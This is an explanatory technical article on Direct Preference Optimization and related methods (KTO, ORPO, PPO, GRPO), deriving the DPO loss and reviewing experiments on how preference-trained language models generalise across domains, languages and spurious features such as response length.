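# How DPO and other offline preference optimisation methods generalise beyond their training distribution

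## How preference optimisation works and what changes outside its training data

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person or another model preferred. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known way to train on a fixed set of such comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning.

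A fixed preference dataset takes its prompts from one forum or product, its responses from a handful of models, and its verdicts from a particular group of annotators. People use the trained model on whatever they like, and researchers have measured large drops in quality when the new prompts differ from those in the dataset. Explaining these drops requires some of the mathematics of the training, starting with what the model can do before preference training.

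### From a pretrained model to preference pairs

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining adjusts its parameters so that it gives high probability to each next token in a very large body of text. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ follows from these single steps, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as a product:

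$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. DPO works entirely with this probability of an exact string.

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

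Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of this. Developers continue the same next-token training on prompts paired with good responses, and the model learns to answer a question and then stop. But Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) point out in *ORPO* that the SFT loss has no term that penalises worse responses, so it does not distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one in the same style.

Preference pairs supply that contrast. A pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for winner, $l$ for loser). The source of the pairs varies, even within a single paper. Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, each ending in two responses from an unidentified language model and a label showing which one a human preferred. They also used human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. For a controlled test on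 film reviews, they used a sentiment classifier to pick the winners. Much of the popular data is now synthetic. According to Lambert, a strong model rates the outputs of other models, and these ratings determine which output wins.

### From comparisons to the DPO loss

To learn from pairs one needs a link between a verdict and some underlying quality. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It assumes that each response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

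$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% probability, and a difference of 2 raises this to 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can't determine the overall level of reward for a prompt.

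The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits an explicit reward model to the pairs. This is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra output layer that produces a single score. A second round of training then adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

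The left-hand term is the average reward of the responses the model writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over those responses of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. It grows as the model drifts from its starting point, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues penalise drift because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and because the model may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

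DPO starts from this same objective and solves it on paper. For a single prompt, writing out the divergence turns the problem into minimising the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)$$

over responses drawn from $\pi$. Now define a new distribution that takes the reference model and tilts it towards high reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

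$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero, its minimum, only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the best model is $\pi^*$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and one response's reward exceeds another's by 0.1, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by $e$, about 2.7.

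This formula is useless for direct computation, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. But one can turn it around and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the intractable term cancels. What remains is a preference probability written purely in terms of a language model and its reference. Replacing the ideal $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximising the probability of the recorded verdicts gives the DPO loss. Write $\rho(y)$ for the probability of a response under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss is then an average over the stored pairs:

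$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\underset{\text{pairs}}{\text{average}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The expression $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward of a response. It replaces the score that a separate reward model would produce. Rafailov and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can represent any reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

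That proof concerns what the formula can express, and the derivation concerns an exact optimum, but actual training uses a finite list of pairs. The RLHF objective averages over responses that the current model writes, whereas the DPO loss averages over responses in a fixed dataset. For each pair, the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. It has no term for responses or prompts outside the dataset. Training affects those through updates to shared parameters, and the derivation does not cover these effects.

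### One pair worked by hand

Consider an example with a single pair and $\beta$ set to 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments. Training starts with the model equal to its reference, so both probability ratios are 1. After some updates, the model might give the chosen response twice its reference probability and the rejected response half its reference probability.

| Quantity | Before | After |
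|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, model probability over reference probability | 1 | 2 |
| Rejected response, model probability over reference probability | 1 | 0.5 |
| Implicit reward of the chosen response | 0.1 × ln 1 = 0 | 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069 |
| Implicit reward of the rejected response | 0.1 × ln 1 = 0 | 0.1 × ln 0.5 = −0.069 |
| Margin (chosen minus rejected) | 0 | 0.139 |
| Preference probability, σ(margin) | 0.500 | 0.535 |
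| Loss, −ln σ(margin) | 0.693 | 0.626 |

Doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one raises the implied preference only from 50% to 53.5%. To reach 90%, the margin would have to be ln 9, or about 2.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ratio for the chosen response would then have to be about 3.5 billion times the ratio for the rejected one. Small changes per token can produce this factor because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If both responses are 100 tokens long, it is enough for the probability of each chosen token to rise by about 12% on average and that of each rejected token to fall by about 10%. The loss does not distinguish the tokens that made the chosen response better from the rest.

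The size of each update also depends on the margin. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. For this pair, the sigmoid factor falls from 0.5 to 0.465. It approaches zero when the implicit reward strongly favours the chosen response, and one when it strongly favours the rejected response.

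The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If training cut the chosen response to half its reference probability and the rejected one to an eighth, the margin would still be 0.139 and the loss would be the same, even though the model had become less likely to write the response people preferred.

### KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO

DPO is an offline method, which means it trains on responses collected beforehand. Because those responses never change, a developer can compute their reference probabilities once and store them, which Lambert recommends to save memory. Two other common methods, KTO and ORPO, also usually run offline. PPO and GRPO are online methods, which train on responses that the current model generates.

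Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable instead of on pairs. It compares each response's log-probability ratio with a reference point, which estimates how far the model has drifted overall from the reference model. The gradient shrinks when the ratio is far above or below that point, so examples that the model already handles well, or that look mislabelled, have little effect on training.

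Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) removes the reference model and merges SFT with preference training. Hong and colleagues add a weighted penalty to the SFT loss on the chosen response. The penalty shrinks as the odds of the chosen response, $p/(1-p)$, rise relative to those of the rejected one. They compute $p$ from the average log-probability per token, so a long response does not score lower just because it is long.

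Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) keeps the explicit reward model. The language model generates new responses, and the reward model scores them. Training subtracts a penalty for drift from the reference model, then raises the probability of responses whose remaining score exceeds the prediction of another network, the value model. The original paper, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), also introduced a clipping rule that removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow band around 1.

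*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for training on mathematics. GRPO drops the value model. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments, and scores each with a reward model. It then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the responses that scored above the mean more likely.

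Online methods score the responses a model generates during training, including any strange new kind of answer it starts to produce. An offline method would leave that answer out of the loss because it trains only on stored responses. Online training can also use prompts that have no stored responses. This advantage is limited because the reward model was trained on a fixed set of comparisons and may misjudge answers unlike those in the set.

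### What can change between training and use

"Outside the training data" covers several different situations. A preference dataset is a sample from a distribution with three parts, and Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, a proposal for a version of DPO that tolerates shifts, write them as factors:

$$P(x)\;\times\;P(y_1,y_2\mid x)\;\times\;P(s\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

The distribution of preference data has three factors: the distribution of prompts, the distribution of response pairs given a prompt, and the distribution of the label $s$ given the prompt and both responses. Any factor can change while the others stay fixed. The response pairs can change in two ways, since responses may differ only in wording or may come from a different writer, so there are four kinds of change in total.

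The prompts may differ from those used in training. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) train models to summarise informal Reddit posts and test them on news articles. They also train models on questions from a forum for engineers and test them on questions from a forum for cooks. The source domain is the kind of data that supplies the preferences, and the target domain is the different kind used for testing.

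Responses may differ from those in the training data in wording but not in meaning. "Boil the eggs for seven minutes" and "Seven minutes in boiling water is enough" give the same advice, but they are different strings, and the model computes a separate probability for each. If a training pair contains only one of them, the other does not appear in the loss for that pair. Translating an answer into another language is a larger change of the same kind.

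The responses in the training data may come from a different model than the one being trained. In the idealised DPO recipe, the reference model writes both responses in every pair, but developers usually reuse public datasets. Rafailov and colleagues, for instance, used human preferences between Reddit summaries written by another SFT model that had gone through similar training. Some recent recipes depart much further from this ideal. According to Lambert, the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took chosen responses from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Once in use, the trained model writes its own answers, which may resemble neither. When the original SFT model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference. This partly remedies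 the mismatch by bringing the reference model closer to the data.

Finally, the standard for judging responses may change even if the prompts and responses do not. Rafailov and colleagues gave GPT-4 two sets of instructions for judging summaries. The first asked which summary better covered the important points of a post. The second also asked which did so without irrelevant detail, and they added it because GPT-4 under the first set preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A long, thorough summary can therefore win under the first set but lose under the second. Jian and Yang count noisy labels and real disagreement among annotators as changes of this kind. They also consider datasets that pool several groups of people, where the proportions of the groups may shift even if no one's preferences change.

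Moving from one domain to another usually changes several of these at once. News articles are longer and more formal than Reddit posts, and readers want different things from a news summary than from a quick recap of a post about relationships. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their domains may differ in style, topic or the implicit criteria behind preferences. Their move from engineering to cooking changes less, because both forums are on Reddit and share a question-and-answer format, but they still expect the way of reasoning to differ. A drop in quality after such a move does not by itself show which change caused it.

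### Win rates and the generalisation gap

Most experiments in this field score a model by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a comparison response. The judge is usually another language model, which is given the prompt, both responses and instructions on what to value, and picks the better response. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, and Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-5-nano. Both teams randomised the order of the two responses because a judge may favour whichever comes first.

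A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the model's responses were compared against. In summarisation, the comparison is commonly the reference summary that comes with the dataset, and in question answering it is commonly the response that people preferred. A win rate of 50% means the model's responses were judged about as good as those texts, whatever their quality. News highlights written by professional editors are presumably harder to beat than a forum user's one-line recap, so the same model could score lower on news without being worse at summarising.

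The generalisation gap is the source-domain win rate minus the target-domain win rate, in percentage points. A model that wins on 80% of source prompts and 55% of target prompts has a gap of 25 points. A negative gap means the model scores higher on the target. For tasks about refusing dangerous requests, Karouzos and colleagues calculate the gap using the share of responses that an automatic moderation service does not flag, instead of the win rate.

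The gap can widen because the model improves less on the target than on the source, or because it gets worse on the target. Suppose the model in this example won 40% of comparisons in both domains before preference training. It then improved by 40 points on the source and 15 on the target, leaving a gap of 25 points. If it had started at 70% in both domains, the same final scores would mean a gain of 10 points on the source and a loss of 15 on the target. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need the starting model's win rate in each domain, measured with the same judge and the same comparison responses.

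## Measured gaps between source and target domains

Rafailov and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in the paper that introduced DPO. They took models trained with DPO and PPO to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. GPT-4 judged the summaries against reference summaries, using the same instructions as for Reddit but with "forum post" changed to "news article". At a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always writes its most probable next token, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to the reference for 36% of the articles, and the PPO model's for 26%. At a temperature of 0.25, which adds a little randomness, the figures were 31% and 23%.

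The same DPO and PPO models had won about 61% and 57% of comparisons on Reddit posts at temperature 0, so their win rates fell by roughly 25 and 31 percentage points on news articles. Rafailov and colleagues took this as initial evidence that DPO generalises about as well as PPO, and called for a more comprehensive study. They did not report a news score for the SFT model that both methods started from, so the test can't show whether DPO improved or harmed the news summaries.

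Later that year, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues did compare the stages of training in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They fine-tuned two base models for summarisation and for following instructions, and had GPT-4 compare the outputs with reference responses on several test distributions. RLHF generalised better than SFT, and its advantage grew as the test data moved further from the training data. RLHF also made outputs much less varied. But they studied online RLHF and left DPO out.

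### The design of the 2026 comparison

Karouzos and colleagues compared three offline methods (DPO, KTO and ORPO) and two online methods (PPO and GRPO) on the same tests. They used each method to train two base models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. OLMo's developers have published its pretraining data, so others can check it for leaked test material.

Two of the paper's three domain pairs go from Reddit posts to news and from engineering questions to cooking questions. The Reddit source has 92,000 human preference pairs. The average prompt in the news target, again CNN/DailyMail, is more than twice as long as the average Reddit prompt. The third domain pair, for safety, appears only in a later version of the paper. Its source is 12,300 pairs of responses to requests about cybercrime, and its target is requests about violence and physical harm.

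The standard setup was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on source data, then preference training on source pairs. The three offline methods were also tested without SFT, training the base model directly on the preferences. All runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Some runs also trained on target-domain data, and these usually did better on the target.

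Volunteers compared pairs of responses to forum questions as a check on the judge, GPT-5-nano, with 60 pairs per forum and three people on each. Excluding ties, the judge agreed with individual volunteers on 62% to 80% of pairs. The volunteers agreed with one another on 69% of the engineering pairs and 77% of the cooking pairs, so the judge was about as reliable as another volunteer.

That is a low bar, because two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Between annotators it averaged only 0.25 on engineering questions and 0.30 on cooking questions. Because people agree so little on which forum answer is more helpful, a difference of two or three points in win rate on this task means little. Karouzos and colleagues ran no such check for summarisation, and instead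 cite earlier validations of GPT-4 as a judge.

### Summarisation

The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B after training on Reddit data only. The last two columns show the change from each stage's starting model, which is the SFT model for the "SFT, then…" rows and the base model for the rest.

| Training | Reddit (%) | News (%) | Gap | Change on Reddit | Change on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
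| None (base model) | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | – | – |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | +14.60 | +20.11 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | +30.30 | +22.02 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | +21.49 | +15.03 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | +1.39 | −0.77 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | +3.00 | +22.71 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | −15.27 | +23.62 |
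| DPO without SFT | 85.17 | 38.29 | 46.88 | +40.20 | +22.33 |
| KTO without SFT | 79.00 | 41.00 | 38.00 | +34.03 | +25.04 |
| ORPO without SFT | 64.22 | 47.60 | 16.62 | +19.25 | +31.64 |

Karouzos and colleagues emphasise that, after SFT, DPO has a far larger gap than GRPO (31.78 points against 3.79). But the two models perform almost equally on news, at 58.09% and 58.78%. Nearly all of the difference between their gaps comes from Reddit, where DPO's win rate is 27 points higher. A developer who cared about both domains would therefore choose the DPO model despite its larger gap.

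PPO's gap is negative partly because it got worse on the source domain, Reddit, where its win rate fell 15 points below that of the SFT model it started from. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the negative gap partly to forgetting, caused by PPO's known training instability, and not to a general skill at summarising. On news, PPO finished only 1.6 points ahead of DPO.

Most of the gap measured after DPO also existed before it. The base model scored 29 points lower on news than on Reddit, and SFT on Reddit data reduced the gap to 23.50. DPO then added 30.30 points on Reddit and 22.02 on news, which widened the gap by about 8 points. Together, SFT and DPO added 44.90 points on Reddit and 42.13 on news.

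DPO's gains in percentage points were about equal on Reddit and news, but they are not fully comparable because a win rate can't exceed 100%. DPO removed three quarters of the SFT model's losses on Reddit but only about a third of its losses on news, so the improvement was much less even by that measure. The news summaries still improved a great deal, although the preference data contained no news.

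After SFT, KTO gave gains similar to DPO's but smaller. ORPO changed almost nothing, so its gap of 25.66 is essentially the gap that SFT had left. Karouzos and colleagues cite this figure and a gap of 38.00 for KTO as signs of the same weakness, but the KTO figure comes from the run without SFT. KTO's gap after SFT, which is the comparable figure, was 29.96.

Skipping SFT before DPO lowered the Reddit score from 89.87% to 85.17%, but the news score fell much further, from 58.09% to 38.29%. Both models trained on the same preference pairs with the same loss, and they would have seemed nearly equal if tested only on Reddit. The SFT data was also Reddit summaries, so the better news score did not come from training on news. ORPO, whose loss includes an SFT term, did better on news without the separate SFT stage than with it.

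A small gap between source and target can mean that a model learned little from the source, as happened with OLMo-3-7B. After SFT and DPO on Reddit data, it won 40.74% of comparisons on Reddit and 41.70% on news, a gap of −0.96 points. The base model had scored 41.78% and 39.14%, so training had barely changed its performance. KTO gave much the same result. ORPO after SFT reached 67.27% on Reddit and 54.00% on news, which was OLMo's best news score from source-only training but also its largest gap, at 13.27 points. When the SFT data included news, DPO on the same Reddit preferences raised OLMo's Reddit win rate to 87.78% and the gap to almost 21 points.

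Karouzos and colleagues also repeated the diversity measurements of Kirk and colleagues. They sampled 16 summaries from Llama for each of 500 news articles and measured how much the summaries of each article differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means identical. SFT on Reddit data scored 0.46. Adding DPO lowered this to 0.24, PPO to 0.21, GRPO to 0.35 and KTO to 0.41, so a loss of variety doesn't separate offline methods (DPO and KTO) from online ones (PPO and GRPO). The loss confirms that preference training on Reddit changes how a model writes about news, but it could equally mean that the model has dropped its worst summaries or that it now writes everything in the style of a Reddit summary.

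### Question answering and the domain-aware judge

After preference training on source data, the gaps between engineering and cooking questions are small, ranging from −7.11 to 2.69 points for Llama and from 2.47 to 5.26 for OLMo. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that helpfulness is largely insensitive to this shift, probably because clarity and directness matter in both forums.

The changes in win rate behind these gaps make the conclusion doubtful. For Llama, the SFT model won 60.74% of comparisons on engineering questions and the DPO model won 60.73%, so DPO produced no gain in the source domain that could transfer. Without SFT, DPO raised the engineering win rate from 54.59% to 64.01%, but the cooking win rate only from 61.37% to 61.96%. KTO without SFT gained 9.63 points on engineering and 0.16 on cooking. The resulting gaps are only 2.05 and 2.69 points because the base model started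 nearly 7 points higher on cooking.

SFT on engineering answers raised OLMo's cooking score from 57.34% to 64.35%. All five preference methods then lowered it, DPO to 57.53%, ORPO to 48.08%, and the other three, including PPO and GRPO, to around 58%. Because PPO and GRPO are online methods, the drop was not specific to offline training. An SFT score that was unusually high by chance would also explain most of the pattern.

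Another problem is what the judge counts as helpful. One user of the cooking forum asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The source-only DPO model answered that the vegetables keep juices from running off the pan, where the fat would smoke and might start a fire. Karouzos and colleagues call this an engineer's answer, one that treats cooking as managing heat and fat. Models trained on cooking data mentioned stock and gravy. The standard judge, asked only which response was more helpful, often favoured either kind.

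They therefore instructed a second judge to act as a culinary expert, prefer ordinary kitchen vocabulary and mark down engineering jargon. With this domain-aware judge, the cooking win rate fell from 60.08% to 57.06% for the source-only SFT model and from 61.45% to 57.62% for the source-only DPO model. They argue from these drops that the near-zero gaps partly reflect an insensitive judge.

The drop of 3 to 4 points is weaker evidence than it looks that the new judge mainly penalises an engineer's manner. A model trained by SFT on cooking answers, and never on the engineering forum, also lost 3.49 points under the new instructions. Its lead over the engineering-trained SFT model shrank slightly, from 4.86 to 4.39 points, when it should have grown if that explanation were right. One comparison fits the explanation better, since a model with SFT on both forums before DPO on engineering preferences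 gained 2.14 points. The experiment does show that changing the judging standard can move the result by more than most of the gaps on this task.

### Safety and transfer between languages

The base models did badly in the safety tests, which measured the share of unflagged responses. Llama scored 38.40% on cybercrime and 32.90% on violence, and OLMo scored 35.94% and 48.22%. After SFT on cybercrime data, the models scored about 39% to 42% on violence. This was a drop of at least 6 points for OLMo, although Karouzos and colleagues call the overall change a marginal improvement.

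The effects of preference training varied widely by method. After GRPO with a reward model from the source data, Llama scored 43.90% on cybercrime and 39.50% on violence. KTO without SFT took OLMo to 74.52% and 76.49%, the best violence score for that model without target-domain data. DPO without SFT took it to 55.20% and 58.12%. Both offline results have small negative gaps because OLMo started 12 points ahead on violence, the target domain. Training improved cybercrime scores more. DPO added 19.26 points on cybercrime and 9.90 on violence, and KTO added 38.58 and 28.27.

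KTO's results also depended heavily on whether SFT came first. After SFT on cybercrime data, KTO's violence score was 61.56% for OLMo and 35.50% for Llama, whereas Llama without SFT reached 70.50%. SFT had the opposite effect with DPO on summarisation, where it improved target performance by 20 points. It's hard to draw a rule about offline methods from these results.

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) found strong transfer from English DPO training to other languages. The researchers trained multilingual models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of a prompt, then tested them on about 1,000 prompts in 17 languages. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt, and an automatic service scored their toxicity. On average across the languages, the probability that at least one of the 25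 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama3-8B.

Li and colleagues traced this cross-lingual transfer to neurons in the model's feed-forward layers. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the text and, when active, makes certain tokens more probable. They found neurons that respond to toxic prompts and promote toxic words in several languages. DPO on English data made these neurons less active, so toxicity fell in the other languages too. The transfer was stronger for languages whose sentences the model represents similarly to their English translations. In mGPT, it was weakest for Hindi, Korean and Czech.

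A change of language that keeps the meaning is a token-level shift, and a change of subject, task or style, as from Reddit to news, is a domain shift. This distinction isn't enough to predict which results will transfer. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly between languages, even to Chinese, which has plenty of training text. Training against toxic continuations may transfer better because the model only has to suppress something it already represents in a form shared across languages, while refusing a request also requires recognising what is being asked.

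Training the models to be less toxic had modest side effects. Their continuations became somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure, and those from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models mostly became less varied. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests in four languages hardly changed, but Li and colleagues only had the resources to run these tests on BLOOM-7.1B. That model scored between 27% and 29% on the multilingual version of MMLU, which has four options per question. Guessing gives 25%, so the score had little room to fall.

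### One direction, small models and few runs

Karouzos and colleagues tested transfer in only one direction for each pair of domains. They trained on Reddit preferences and tested on news, but not the reverse. The reverse experiment would help to show whether the 32-point gap comes from poor transfer or from news summaries being harder to beat. If a model trained on news preferences also won more often on Reddit than on news, the difficulty of news would explain much of the gap.

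They also appear to have trained each configuration only once, since they fixed the random seeds and reported one score per configuration with no spread across runs. Li and colleagues, by contrast, averaged the mGPT results over five training runs. Unless something went badly wrong, a single run is enough to show that DPO raised Llama's news score by 22 points, but it isn't enough for the question-answering results, where many of the gaps are about 2 points or less. With 500 test prompts, for example, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of prompts alone, and variation between training runs would add to that.

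Both models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Karouzos and colleagues note that larger ones may behave differently. The learning rate used for DPO is also unclear. The first version of the paper gives 0.000001 and the later version gives ten times that, but the summarisation scores are the same in both. A learning rate that was too low for OLMo could explain why OLMo learned so little from DPO, but the discrepancy makes this hard to judge.

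### Three readings of the gap

A model can show a large gap between source and target domains after preference training because it learned features specific to the source domain, lost general ability, or improved more on the source domain than elsewhere without getting worse at anything. All three explanations can be partly true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions.

| Reading | Target score, compared with the starting model | Tasks unrelated to the preferences | Other signs to look for |
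|---|---|---|---|
| Learned source features | Rises or falls, depending on whether the features suit the target | Little change | Target responses show the source's habits. The gap shrinks if those habits no longer predict which training response wins. |
| Lost general ability | Falls, or rises less than it otherwise would | Scores fall | Many different targets suffer, including ones where the source's style would do no harm. |
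| Unequal gains with no loss | Rises or stays level | No change | Target responses show no harmful habit from the source. Much of what the model learned is useful only there. |

In the first version of their paper, Karouzos and colleagues judged the summarisation gap most consistent with "overfitting to source-correlated cues rather than uniform loss of task competence". Llama's win rate after DPO rose in both domains, which counts against a uniform loss. But the results fit unequal gains just as well as overfitting. The figures would be the same if the model had learned to write better summaries in general, and also learned some things that only Reddit readers want, without getting any worse at summarising news.

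The later version drops the comparison with lost competence and calls the gaps "consistent with overfitting in-domain". It proposes that they arise because offline training uses a fixed set of source preferences, and each step strengthens whatever distinguishes the chosen responses in that set. Karouzos and colleagues did not isolate any such feature in the Reddit summaries or show that removing it improves the news summaries. Their best evidence for a learned habit is the engineer's answer about the turkey, which comes from the task with the smallest gaps.

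The rise on news does not rule out a loss of general ability. A model could lose some knowledge or reasoning skill and still gain 22 points by learning to write the kind of summary the judge prefers. Detecting such a loss would require tests of mathematics, coding or factual knowledge before and after the same preference training, which Karouzos and colleagues did not run.

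## How the loss picks up features that only correlate with preference

Karouzos and colleagues suspected that offline training strengthens whatever sets the chosen responses apart in the source data, but they did not isolate any such feature in the Reddit summaries. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) mathematically analyse a case where people's preferences depend only on quality, but good responses happen to be longer. They conclude that DPO will almost always teach the model to favour length, and that more data from the same source won't help. Both conclusions hold for most realistic data, but there is an exception that affects how to interpret them.

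### A policy made of features and weights

Their policy is much simpler than a language model. It describes each response by a fixed list of numbers, its features $\phi(x,y)$, and gives each feature a weight. The probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of the weighted sum:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$$

This policy is called log-linear because a response's log-probability is linear in the features, apart from a constant for each prompt. Training changes only the weights $\theta$. In a language model, training can also change the features, and the implicit reward also depends on a response's exact wording.

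Core features make a response better, and all other features are spurious. Moya and colleagues, who call core features causal, assume that people's preferences would not change if only a response's spurious features changed.

For each pair, let $\Delta\phi$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and let $w$ be the policy's weights minus the reference model's. The difference in implicit reward is then $\beta\,w\cdot\Delta\phi$, and the DPO loss for the pair becomes

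$$-\log\sigma(\beta\,w\cdot\Delta\phi)$$

This is logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from features. Explicit reward models usually use the same loss, and the paper extends its results to them. PPO or GRPO with a learned reward model can therefore have the same problem, so this problem doesn't by itself explain why an offline method would generalise worse than an online one.

### Two routes to spurious weight

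At the start of training, every margin is zero, and each pair pushes the weights along its own $\Delta\phi$ with equal strength, so the first full-dataset step moves the weights in proportion to $\mu$, the average of $\Delta\phi$. If winners are longer than losers on average, the length weight rises on that step.

Later steps could undo that rise. To find where the weights settle, Moya and colleagues assume that the margins $\beta\,w\cdot\Delta\phi$ stay well below 1, which allows the approximation $\sigma(z)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$. The average gradient is then zero when

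$$\Sigma\,w=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of average products of feature differences. With one core feature and one spurious feature, each scaled to have an average squared difference of 1, solving for the spurious weight gives

$$w_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s-\kappa\,\mu_c}{1-\kappa^2}$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the average winner-minus-loser differences in the core and spurious features, and $\kappa$ is the average product of the two differences, so it is positive if the better response in a pair also tends to be longer.

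A spurious feature can get a nonzero weight through a mean difference. If winners are longer on average, length gets a positive weight even if it is unrelated to quality ($\kappa=0$). A spurious feature can also get a nonzero weight through its correlation with the core feature, which the paper calls leakage. Suppose better responses tend to be longer, but winners are no longer than losers on average. Then $\mu_s$ is zero, $\kappa\mu_c$ is positive, and the length weight is negative. The policy learns to penalise length because long responses win less often than their quality would predict. When winners are longer and length also correlates with quality, the two effects have opposite signs.

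Moya and colleagues prove that if there is a mean difference or a correlation with core features, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero. This means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, like a line on a plane, which a randomly placed point has no chance of hitting. In the two-feature formula, the exceptions are the cases where $\mu_s = \kappa\mu_c$.

In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe only the mean-difference route, arguing that DPO amplifies any feature of the environment that is more common in preferred outputs than in rejected ones. In their tests on recommendation systems built from language models, DPO made the systems recommend popular items more often and obscure items less often. But under the formula, a mean difference alone doesn't determine a feature's final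 weight, because the feature's correlation with the core feature can offset it.

### The formula applied to 1,000 pairs

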